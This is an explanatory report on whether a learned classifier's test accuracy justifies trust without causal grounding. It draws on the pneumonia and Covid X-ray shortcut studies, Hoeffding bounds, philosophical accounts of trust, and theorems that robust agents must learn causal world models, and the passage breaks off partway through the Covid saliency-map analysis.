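# Whether reliable performance without causal grounding supports trust in learned classifiers

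## How learned classifiers are tested, and what it is to trust one

A learned classifier assigns inputs to categories by a rule fitted to labelled examples. Such classifiers filter spam, grade loan applicants and flag disease in medical scans. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained one to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. It did well on new X-rays from the same two places, but much of that success very probably had nothing to do with lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled "pneumonia", against 1.2% of the NIH images, and X-rays contain many small clues to where they were taken, such as a metal token that technicians place on the patient. A classifier that responds to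 the token can separate high-risk images from low-risk ones without using any information about the patient's chest.

Is accuracy on new cases enough to make a classifier trustworthy, or must its outputs also be causally connected to the property it is meant to detect?

Zech and colleagues scored their pneumonia classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by which of the two hospitals they had attended scored 0.861. When the researchers tested the classifier on each hospital separately, so that the image's origin could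 no longer help, its score fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

They then ran an experiment with groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals varied. With the cases split evenly, a classifier scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, the score at the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the score in Indiana fell to 0.641. The network that identified an image's hospital over 99.9% of the time for these two hospitals was a separate one trained for that purpose. We can therefore only infer that the pneumonia classifiers also used the hospital, though it is hard to see what else would explain the experiment's results. Researchers later found similar faults in classifiers for Covid-19.

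### Training and testing

In this example, pneumonia is the target property, the one the classifier is supposed to detect. The training data are pairs of an input (an X-ray) and a label ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) makes the standard assumption that the pairs are independent random draws from a single population, represented as a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A learning algorithm searches a large set of candidate rules and returns one that does well on the training pairs, but its makers want a rule that does well on the next draw. A rule's accuracy is the probability that it correctly labels a new case from the population. This is its statistical reliability, the proportion of correct outputs over a stated population of cases.

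Accuracy is a crude measure for some purposes. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 99% accurate on them while missing every case. This is one reason medical researchers prefer AUC. Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. In Seldin's example, a fire alarm protects a house worth three million kroner, and a needless call to the fire brigade costs two thousand, so a missed fire can cost far more than a false alarm. These complications matter in practice but don't change the philosophical question, so what follows refers simply to "accuracy".

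Counting a classifier's mistakes on its training examples is not a reliable way to estimate its error rate on new inputs. One of the simplest learning algorithms gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. It makes no mistakes on the training examples, since the most similar example to each is itself, but this tells us nothing about how it will do on new inputs. More generally, a rule that an algorithm has picked for its fit to certain data will tend to look better on those data than it is. Seldin compares training to picking an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

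So developers split their examples in two. They use one part, the training set, to find a rule, and keep the other, the test set, only to measure the accuracy of the rule they settle on. This is called a held-out test. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that every example in the test set could have been used to find a better rule. But because accuracy is measured on separate examples, "anything goes on the training set", as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes in its description of Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025).

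Classical statistical learning theory offers another way to get a guarantee, which is to restrict the set of candidate rules so severely that a lucky fit becomes unlikely. Grote and colleagues explain that this helps little with modern neural networks because the sets of rules they search are too rich for the theory to yield a useful bound. A network trained on pure noise will fit the noise closely and then fail on the next sample. Most of the evidence that current systems will work on new data therefore comes from held-out tests.

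### What a test guarantees

A classifier that gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right has a measured accuracy of 95%. Nobody observes its true accuracy, which is its accuracy over the whole population. The question is how far apart the two can be.

The classifier is either right or wrong on each case. Write 1 for right and 0 for wrong. As Seldin observes, if the test cases played no part in choosing the classifier, these ones and zeros behave like independent flips of a biased coin whose bias is the true accuracy. Estimating accuracy is then the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin, and an inequality proved by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding answers it. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, it bounds the probability that a sum of independent, bounded random quantities lies far from its expected value. For n quantities that each lie between 0 and 1, dividing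 the sum by n turns it into a statement about averages:

P( |measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To get 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin ε:

ε = √( ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n ) = √( ln 40 / 2n )

The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.689, so with n = 10,000 the margin is √(3.689 / 20,000), or 0.0136. With at least 95% confidence, true accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of measured accuracy, which is between 93.6% and 96.4% for the classifier above. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so it is 4.3 points with 1,000 cases and 13.6 with 100. Raising the confidence level has a smaller effect. Going from 95% to 99% with 10,000 cases widens the margin only to 1.6 points.

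The bound is also conservative, because it has to hold for any true accuracy. For a classifier whose true accuracy is about 95%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin closer to 0.4 percentage points.

"Confidence" here describes the procedure. Before anyone draws the test cases, there is at most a 5% chance that the test result will be off by more than the margin. Grote and colleagues stress that the timing matters because once the sample is drawn, it is either representative or not, and we cannot use the theorem to determine which.

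All of this depends on four conditions, and the pneumonia study shows how three of them can give way.

The test cases must come from the same population as the cases on which people will use the classifier. A difference between the two populations is a distribution shift, and Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound on accuracy after one. Moving the pneumonia classifier to Indiana was a distribution shift. Using it in only one of the two hospitals that had supplied its training data was a less obvious shift, because the test population combined patients from both. The figure of 0.931 therefore did not measure its performance on Mount Sinai's patients alone. Shifts also happen without a change of place. Grote and colleagues mention that mutations in the Covid-19 virus made its early symptoms lose their predictive value, and that a forecast that guides policy can change what it forecasts. Research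 on robustness, the study of how stable performance remains under such changes, relies on experiments and offers no guarantee like Hoeffding's.

The draws must be independent. The 112,120 NIH images came from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. Two X-rays of the same person resemble each other, so a classifier that is wrong about one is more likely to be wrong about the other. In the extreme case where every patient contributed four identical images, 10,000 images would amount to 2,500 cases and the margin would double to 2.7 points. Zech and colleagues kept all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set, which stops a classifier from scoring well by recognising patients from its training images but does not make the images within the test set independent of each other.

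Nobody may choose the classifier by its score on that test set. If a developer tries 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, each has its own chance of a lucky score. Adding up those chances widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.3, which is tolerable. But the sum covers only classifiers fixed in advance. Developers usually look at a score, change something and try again, so the later candidates depend on the test set. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt 2015) illustrates the danger with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one inevitably appears to have one. Grote and colleagues state the strict rule that a test set should be used only once. Hardly anyone follows it on public benchmarks, where many teams compete on the same test for years, and critics worry that the winning models exploit quirks of the data.

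Finally, the labels must be correct. A test measures agreement with the labels, so if 3% of them are wrong, the classifier's real accuracy can be up to 3 percentage points higher or lower than the test result, in addition to any statistical error. For Mount Sinai, the researchers labelled 405 radiologists' reports by hand and trained a program on these to label the rest. They counted an image as positive when the radiologist had explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, but a doctor diagnoses pneumonia from the X-ray together with the patient's symptoms. Most of the labels were therefore a program's classification of what a radiologist had written, not a diagnosis, and adding test cases would not have corrected this.

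### A guarantee that ignores the method

The calculation does not depend on how the classifier reaches its answers. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, derived bounds that depend only on the range of the quantities and their mean, or their mean and variance. If two classifiers each get 9,500 of the 10,000 cases right, one by responding to cloudy patches in the lungs and the other by responding to metal tokens, we can be equally confident that each has a true accuracy between 93.6% and 96.4%. If the four conditions hold, the classifier that responds to tokens will continue to be right about 95% of the time.

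A held-out test measures a classifier's accuracy regardless of how the classifier works, which is a great strength. Zech and colleagues used a network with nearly seven million adjustable parameters, and they called their means of finding out which features drove its predictions "inexact". If people had to understand such a network before measuring its accuracy, they would never measure it. The held-out test works equally well for a neural network, a rule of thumb or someone who claims to be clairvoyant.

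People who think performance is enough argue that a doctor wants correct answers, that the test measures how often she will get them, and that a classifier's method matters only as evidence of whether the test conditions will continue to hold. Their opponents reply that an output that is correct because of a metal token in the X-ray doesn't inform the doctor about her patient's lungs, however often such outputs are correct. The dispute depends largely on whether this objection is more than a worry about distribution shift. Zech and colleagues discuss a relevant case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a tube. A classifier that detected tubes might do well at many hospitals, since the treatment is the same everywhere, but in an emergency department it could miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been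 treated yet. This failure can be described as a shift from treated to untreated patients, or as evidence that the classifier never detected collapsed lungs at all.

Researchers have not settled which description is better, partly because they mean different things by "reliable". In their overview, Grote and colleagues identify at least four uses. Some writers mean accuracy on the population that supplied the training data, and others mean stability when the population changes. A third group considers how people use the system. They point out that a doctor who sees the output still has to weigh it against everything else she knows, so a good test score does not show that she will make better decisions, and ideally one would run a clinical trial. Others ask whether the model uses the right features internally. Grote and colleagues conclude that the field does not yet have the technical tools,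 or a clear enough understanding of the problems, to give clear-cut guarantees of reliability in any of these senses. This report uses "statistical reliability" in the narrow sense defined earlier, which leaves open whether anything else is needed.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform as expected. Commuters rely on the bus and may say they trust it, but most philosophers think that trust in the full sense involves more than reliance. They usually cite how people respond when things go wrong. A car's owner is disappointed when it fails to start, whereas someone whose friend gives away a secret has been betrayed and is owed an apology.

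Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey philosophical work on the difference between trust and trustworthiness and how it applies to machines. They treat trust as an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness as a property of the person or thing trusted that makes the trust appropriate. Either can occur without the other. A woman practised psychiatry in Britain for about twenty years without any medical qualification; her patients presumably trusted her, although she was not trustworthy. Prejudice produces the opposite error when people refuse to believe a reliable witness because of her accent or race.

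Philosophers commonly analyse trust as reliance plus a further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which shaped the modern debate, proposes that to trust people is to rely on their good will towards you. Later accounts are similar. Karen Jones says the further factor is the expectation that the other person will be moved, directly and favourably, by the thought that you are counting on her. Russell Hardin says it is an assessment of the other person's motives. Carolyn McLeod ties it to the other person's willingness to do what you trust them to do, and Katherine Hawley ties it to their commitments.

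Several writers whom Durán and Pozzi discuss conclude that trusting a pneumonia classifier is a category mistake, because it has no good will and has made no commitments. Mark Ryan would have people drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI". Joanna Bryson adds a practical objection, that talk of trustworthy machines gives companies a way to shift blame onto their products. The rational-choice account avoids both objections because it gives trust no moral content. On this account, to trust something is to judge it likely enough to do what you expect, and one can plainly judge a classifier that way. The critics answer that this reduces trust to reliance and leaves no way to explain why betrayal differs from disappointment.

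Defenders of trust in machines have tried to find something in between. Some ascribe a thin kind of agency to AI systems. Chen, for example, describes a disposition to prove reliable when others extend their trust. Philip Nickel suggests that a doctor who gives a system some authority over her decisions is holding its designers to an obligation, and Margit Sutrop suggests that only the designers can be objects of trust. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues hold that trust begins when a user stops checking. On their account, a doctor who watches a diagnostic system do well for a while and then stops checking it already trusts it in a simple form. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this differs from reliance, since people rely on plenty of things without monitoring them. Whether or not "trust" is the right word, the proposal describes what happens in clinics rather well, but it leaves open whether the doctor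 was entitled to stop checking.

Her entitlement is an epistemic matter. Phrases like "trustworthy AI" conflate two questions, whether I may believe the output and whether anyone wrongs me if it fails or if somebody acts on it. An example from Durán and Pozzi shows how easily this happens. They describe a network that sorts photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. They grant that it could be called reliable but deny that anyone should trust it, chiefly because a judge who sentenced people on the shape of their noses would violate due process and their right to equal treatment. That objection is sound, and it would hold even if every output were true, but it doesn't address whether 95% accuracy on a set of photographs gives anyone reason to believe the network's output for the next face. Developers' good intentions don't give anyone reason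 to believe an output either, since conscientious developers who care about patients could release a pneumonia classifier that responds to metal tokens.

Some recent work separates the epistemic question of trust, the subject here, from the moral one, though papers differ on where the line falls. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) bases rational trust on demonstrated reliability together with factors such as the system's fit with the domain and openness about its limits, and holds that users who find these missing are right to withhold belief. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) examines what makes a system worthy of reliance, as opposed to merely accurate or popular with its users. Its conditions include that users can inspect and contest an output and that the system does not marginalise what they already know, so its account takes in part of the moral question.

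An old analysis treats trust as reliance plus something more, such as good will. If good will is set aside, the narrower question is whether trustworthiness in the epistemic sense is statistical reliability alone or reliability plus some further factor. Computational reliabilists, who hold that suitable indicators of an algorithm's reliability justify belief in its output, think this factor need not be anything about the algorithm's inner workings. The main rival candidate is causal grounding, a causal connection between the target property and the output that explains why the output is correct.

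## What causal grounding means

Causal grounding has to mean a particular kind of causal connection between the target property and the output, because requiring only some causal connection excludes very little. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that every statistical association has some causal structure behind it. If that is right, even metal tokens and pneumonia have a causal link of sorts, since somebody combined X-rays from a hospital with many pneumonia cases and X-rays from a hospital with few.

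### Three kinds of connection

In the simplest case, the target causes the feature the classifier uses. Pneumonia fills part of a lung with fluid, the fluid shows up on the X-ray as a cloudy patch (an opacity), and the classifier responds to the patch.

Sometimes the target and the feature share a cause instead. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. The needle doesn't cause the storm, and the storm comes too late to have moved the needle.

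Finally, a feature may correlate with the target only because of how the data was collected. In the pneumonia study, the token correlated with the disease because of which images the researchers pooled. A patient at Mount Sinai gets the same token on her X-ray whether or not she has pneumonia.

The opacity clearly provides grounding and the token clearly doesn't, but the barometer is a harder case. If someone could prevent the storm and leave the pressure low, the barometer would still fall, so its reading depends on the storm's cause and not on the storm. But low pressure does explain why the forecast is correct each time someone reads the instrument. If this didn't count as grounding, no forecast could be grounded, because a future event can't cause a present output. It seems better to count shared causes as a weaker kind of grounding. For example, smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow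 fingers, and a classifier that detected cancer from yellow fingers would still report it in patients whom surgeons had cured.

A stricter proposal would limit a classifier to features that cause the target. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, can seem to support this, because it favours features with a causal link to the target over mere correlates, on the ground that causal features tend to stay stable across domains. But a rule that allowed only causes would exclude most diagnosis. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from fever, cough and lung opacities, which are all effects of the disease. A classifier limited to causes would have to rely on the patient's age and exposure to infection instead.

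The stricter proposal would also let in some of the wrong features. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses classifiers that distinguish gulls from warblers by whether the picture contains water. He points out that the background plausibly influences which animals are there. The water is then one cause of a gull being in the picture, whereas the beak's appearance is an effect of the bird being a gull. A classifier restricted to causes would keep the water and discard the beak. The survey doesn't restrict features to causes. Some of the methods it covers use the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable adds information about the target.

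Causal chains that run through people's decisions are difficult for any definition of causal grounding to handle. When a classifier detects collapsed lungs from chest tubes, the disease does cause the output, but only because a doctor has already diagnosed it. This may be good enough for counting collapsed lungs in old records, but it is no help in an emergency department. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the target in the training data without being suitably connected to it, and that fails when the correlation breaks. What counts as "suitable" depends partly on the intended use and partly on how one models the origin of the data, which Vandenburgh calls a difficult problem for shortcut detection.

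### Intervention and invariance

To show the differences in a diagram, let S be a sign in the lungs and M a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

```
disease ────> sign S ────> output
   :
hospital ───> mark M ────> output
```

Arrows run from causes to effects. The dotted line shows an association that exists only because images were pooled. A classifier may use either route to the output, or both.

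An intervention sets a variable from outside, bypassing its usual causes. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, writes do(M = 1) for putting the mark on an image by hand. Doing so cuts the arrows into M and leaves the arrows out of M unchanged. In a causal diagram, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. To calculate the result of an intervention, one deletes the factor for the variable that was set and keeps the others.

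Seeing a mark on an X-ray therefore differs from adding one. In a pool where most marked images come from sick patients, P(disease | M = 1) is high. P(disease | do(M = 1)) is the overall rate of disease, because adding a mark to an X-ray doesn't change whether the patient is sick.

Richens and Everitt use a broad class of interventions called local interventions, which change a variable's value by applying a function that doesn't depend on any other variable. Fixing the variable at one value is a special case. Other examples are moving an object a few centimetres across a picture and swapping "yes" and "no". Choosing among local interventions at random gives a mixture, such as adding noise. They model many distribution shifts this way.

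A relation is invariant across environments if it stays the same in all of them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) connects invariance with causes. If a target Y is a function of its direct causes plus random error, then the function and the distribution of the error stay the same however the causes vary between environments, provided nobody intervenes on Y itself.

Diagnosis often violates the proviso, because hospitals differ in the share of their patients who are sick, which is a difference in Y. Suppose a sign is present in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half of all patients are sick, a patient with the sign has a 90% chance of having the disease. If 5% are sick, her chance is only 32%. The inference from sign to disease has changed, even though the disease still produces the sign just as often.

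This may explain why some methods avoid relying on effects of the target. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) treats the mechanisms by which features cause the target as general across domains, and those by which the target causes features as specific to each domain. But if the way a disease produces a sign is stable, a doctor who knows the local rate of the disease can correct for it with Bayes' theorem. The sign is still grounded, though she needs that rate to interpret it.

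### A sign and a mark

Suppose that half of all patients are sick and that, at every hospital, the sign S is present in 90% of sick patients and absent in 90% of healthy ones. In the training pool, 95% of the sick patients come from a hospital whose scanner leaves the mark M, and 95% of the healthy patients come from a hospital whose scanner doesn't. M therefore matches the disease in 95% of the pool, compared with 90% for S. S and M are also independent given disease status, so the sign is equally common with and without the mark among sick patients, and the same is true among healthy ones.

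Of every 1,000 patients in the pool, on average:

| | M matches the disease | M does not match |
|---|---|---|
| S matches the disease | 855 | 45 |
| S does not match | 95 | 5 |

A rule that follows S classifies 900 of them correctly, and a rule that follows M classifies 950 correctly. A rule that uses both can do no better than M alone. The choice between S and M matters only for the 140 patients on whom they disagree, and M is right for 95 of these. The most accurate rule therefore follows M every time and gives the same outputs as a rule that ignores S. S would matter only if the classifier also reported its confidence, since its output is right 99% of the time when S and M agree and 68% of the time when they don't.

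This rule scores about 95% on a held-out test from the same pool, and that score is accurate. With 10,000 cases, the margin of error is well under one percentage point, small enough to tell 95% from 90%. A developer who chooses by test score will therefore choose M without making a statistical mistake.

At another hospital, the rule is right as often as M matches the disease there. If a hospital has both scanners and sends each patient to whichever is free, the rule will be right 50% of the time. But wherever M matches the disease in more than 90% of cases, the rule is more accurate than S. At a hospital where M matches in 92% of cases, using S instead would mean two fewer correct diagnoses per hundred patients. People who think performance is enough can fairly ask what that hospital would gain by using S.

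The most accurate rule follows the mark because the sign is an imperfect indicator of the disease. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) analyses a similar effect in linear models whose causal features produce the label and share a common cause with the non-causal ones. On average, such a model gives the non-causal features no weight unless measurement error in the causal features makes them useful. Adding noise to the non-causal features shifts weight back to the causal ones. The same happens here, although the disease causes the sign rather than the reverse. If a developer flips the mark at random in a tenth of the training images, its match with the disease falls from 95% to 86%, and the most accurate rule then follows the sign.

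Setting M by hand shows what the rule depends on. If someone adds the mark to every image, the M rule calls every patient sick and is right about half of them. If someone instead removes the mark from every image that has it and adds it to every image that doesn't, the M rule's accuracy drops to 5%. Neither change affects any patient's lungs, and the S rule's accuracy stays at 90% in both cases. An ordinary held-out test can't show the M rule's dependence on the mark, because M goes with the disease in the test images just as it did in training.

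On its own, though, an experiment like this shows that the classifier uses the edited feature, but not whether the feature is a good one to use. If someone painted opacities into X-rays at random, the S rule would also fall to 50%, because any method that relies on evidence fails when the evidence is forged.

To find that out, one would have to control who has the disease. If an experimenter could make everyone sick, the S rule would classify 90% of patients as sick, and if she could make everyone healthy, it would classify 10% as sick. The M rule would classify half of them as sick in both cases, because changing a patient's health doesn't change the scanner. Infecting patients to test software would be unethical, but there are substitutes. Vandenburgh describes shortcut detection as changing the target while holding the background fixed, for instance by replacing a gull with a warbler in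 front of the same water. For X-rays, one could compare images of a patient from the same scanner before and after she recovers.

### Grounded outputs and grounded steps

A classifier can use an irrelevant variable along the way and still give perfectly grounded outputs. Vandenburgh has a neat example. A model receives two variables, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to report whether x is 1. It calculates

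z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "x = 1" if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is. When x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3. The model never errs, and changing y never changes its answer, although y enters the calculation and has nothing to do with x. A method that estimates which inputs mattered most to a particular output could reasonably list y as a factor when both variables are 1. Vandenburgh concludes that evidence of this kind is defeasible. It suggests that something may be wrong, but he holds that the model still meets safety, a condition on knowledge that comes up later.

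Small changes can make the model's use of y harmful. If someone raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1.2, the model wrongly answers "x = 0" whenever x is 1 and y is 0. If the formula is z = x + 0.6y with the original threshold, the model is wrong when x is 0 and y is 1. All these versions score 100% on a pool where x and y are always equal. People do adjust thresholds, for example because missing a disease is worse than a false alarm. So someone who cares only about outputs still has some reason to look at the model's steps.

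Conversely, a network might detect the sign S in its early layers but base its output on M. Finding information about the lungs in a classifier's layers therefore doesn't show that its outputs depend on the lungs. Since people rely on the outputs, "causal grounding" here refers to outputs unless stated otherwise.

### What robust agents must know

So far, causal grounding and reliability look like separate properties. Richens and Everitt prove that at one extreme causal knowledge and reliability come together.

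Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns agents, which they define broadly enough to include classifiers. An agent makes a decision based on observations, and a utility function scores the result. For a classifier, the decision is a label, and the score can be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best achievable. Richens and Everitt suppose that something in the environment changes and that the agent, given a description of the change, must produce a decision rule for the new conditions without retraining.

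They make two main assumptions. The first is that the decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that determine the score. This holds for ordinary classification, since labelling an X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. The second is that no single rule is optimal for every distribution of the environment's variables, because otherwise an agent could learn that one rule and ignore any change in the distribution.

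Suppose the agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it can't observe. Then someone who knows the utility function and which variables exist can use the agent's rules alone to reconstruct the causal diagram of everything that influences the score, with all the probabilities. This holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions need finely tuned probabilities or utilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with the right causal model has enough information to work out the best rule for any such mixture of interventions.

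The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. This example is adapted from one in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, where the variables have no medical meaning. Suppose 30% of patients not exposed to an infection are sick, compared with 90% of those exposed. An agent that can't see the patient guesses "sick" or "healthy" and scores a point if it is right.

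If an experimenter prevents all exposure, the best guess is "healthy", which is right 70% of the time. If she instead prevents exposure with probability q and otherwise makes everyone sick, "healthy" is right with probability 0.7q and "sick" with probability 1 − 0.7q. The two are equal when q = 5/7, so an optimal agent switches its guess there. An observer who has never seen a patient can therefore calculate the 70% by varying q and finding where the agent switches. To find the rate of sickness among exposed patients, the observer can have everyone exposed with probability q and otherwise made healthy. The agent now switches at q = 5/9, which gives a 90% chance of sickness. The chance of sickness is therefore 30% without exposure and 90% with it, even when the experimenter controls exposure, so exposure is a cause of the disease.

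The general proof repeats this kind of step, starting from the direct causes of the score and working back to their causes. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, to test how the accuracy of the reconstructed model varied with the agent's regret.

The same joint distribution of labels and features can usually arise from labels that cause features or from features that cause labels, but the two cases respond differently to interventions. The theorem therefore implies that a classifier that adapts to such interventions must have learned which direction is correct. Without further assumptions, it can't learn this from labelled examples from one population, however many it has. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the learning problem. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient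 has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients, so to make good decisions she has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

So anyone who demands reliability under all these changes is also demanding causal knowledge. The two sides mainly disagree about reliability over a narrower range, such as the M rule's record at hospitals where the mark matches the disease in more than 90% of cases.

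Even at the extreme, the theorem shows that the agent has causal knowledge, but an agent can have that knowledge and still give outputs that aren't causally grounded. An agent that knows everything about the example of the sign and the mark follows M in the original pool, because that is most accurate. It switches to S if told that someone has randomised the marks, and if told that someone has reversed them, it reads them backwards and is right 95% of the time. A rule that always follows S gives grounded outputs everywhere but isn't robust in the theorem's sense, because its regret is 5 percentage points in the pool and 45 if someone randomises the signs and leaves the marks alone.

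### The limits of the theorem

One of two objections in an Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorem learns of them directly. Richens and Everitt make the good point in reply that knowing what has changed makes the task easier, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. But an ordinary trained classifier applies one fixed rule everywhere, and the second assumption implies that no fixed rule is optimal under every change. Such a classifier therefore can't have zero regret, so the exact theorem doesn't apply to it.

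The other objection is that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but this doesn't show that the agent contains such a model as a distinct part and consults it. The post compares this with the theorem that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if maximising some utility function, which doesn't show that their brain stores one. The objection seems right, though it is more a problem for the phrase "world model" than for the mathematics.

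The theorem also doesn't cover tasks in which the inputs determine the answer. If the agent observes everything relevant to its score, one rule is best under all conditions, and the second assumption therefore fails. Vandenburgh's model, for example, reads x in order to report x, so it will be right under any distribution of x and y without any causal knowledge.

Two restrictions on the range of changes matter more for medical classifiers. First, Richens and Everitt require robustness to local interventions on all the environment's variables. They expect agents robust to fewer changes to have a less complete model but still some causal knowledge, and they leave open how much knowledge. Second, they list selection bias among the shifts that interventions don't naturally represent. Selection often produces the third kind of connection, where a mark is associated with a disease because of how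 someone chose the images.

Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves things around a factory. This also matters for classifiers if, for example, a diagnosis leads to treatment and the treatment affects the outcome the hospital uses to score the diagnosis.

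Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. If it can reach every goal made up of at most n steps, and fails at most a proportion δ more often than the best possible agent, then its choices determine each probability P of moving from one state to another to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

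With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 51 steps, the margin is about 0.11. Accurate models were also recovered from agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, even when the agents failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

But the formula gives no result for n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that this limit is real. An agent can be optimal for goals it must reach immediately after its first action without having learned anything about how the environment works. A classifier that labels one image at a time resembles this agent more than it resembles a planner. Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, so a system's robustness to shifts is stronger evidence of causal knowledge than its versatility at new tasks.

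Two papers from 2026 allow for agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) finds that random behaviour makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still needs a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret over a stated family of tasks, which is much closer to what developers measure. From such an agent one can approximately recover what would happen if it took a given action, but not in general what would have happened had it acted differently on a particular occasion.

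Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will distinguish internal states that its goals never test. In the training pool of the worked example, the most accurate rule does not need to distinguish having the disease from having been scanned at the hospital with the mark, so a high score there is no evidence that a classifier distinguishes them.

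## Evidence that accurate classifiers use the wrong features

In the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, many research groups announced neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out which features they used. The study is now the standard example of shortcut learning, in which a classifier learns to make accurate predictions from the wrong features. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, but the figures below come from the 2020 preprint.

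### Covid-19 in chest X-rays

Images of a new disease are scarce, so researchers took Covid X-rays from wherever they could. DeGrave and colleagues followed the common practice of taking positive and negative images from different sources. Their negative X-rays came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used for pneumonia, and their positive ones came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific papers and websites. Any systematic difference between the two collections could therefore be used to predict the label. The source determined the label completely, whereas in the pneumonia study the hospital was only a strong predictor. Joseph Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this "worst-case confounding" lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

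The researchers also built a second dataset that looked safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. One hospital supplied 96,270 negative images, and several hospitals in the same regional system supplied 1,596 positive ones. But technicians had taken about 58% of the positive images with the X-rays passing through the patient from front to back, compared with about 5% of the negative ones.

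DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The networks scored AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the sources they were trained on, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Since guessing scores 0.5, they lost about half of their advantage over guessing in one case and 60% in the other.

The drop persisted when the researchers relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid. They did this because papers tend to print X-rays in which the disease is visible, whereas the original Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have clear lungs. Even a classifier that used only the lungs would do worse on such patients. The drop also persisted with simpler networks, which some earlier work had suggested would be less prone to shortcuts.

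To find out which features the networks used, they started with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output. Their method blends an X-ray with Covid-negative images in varying proportions and measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel in each blend. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's corners.

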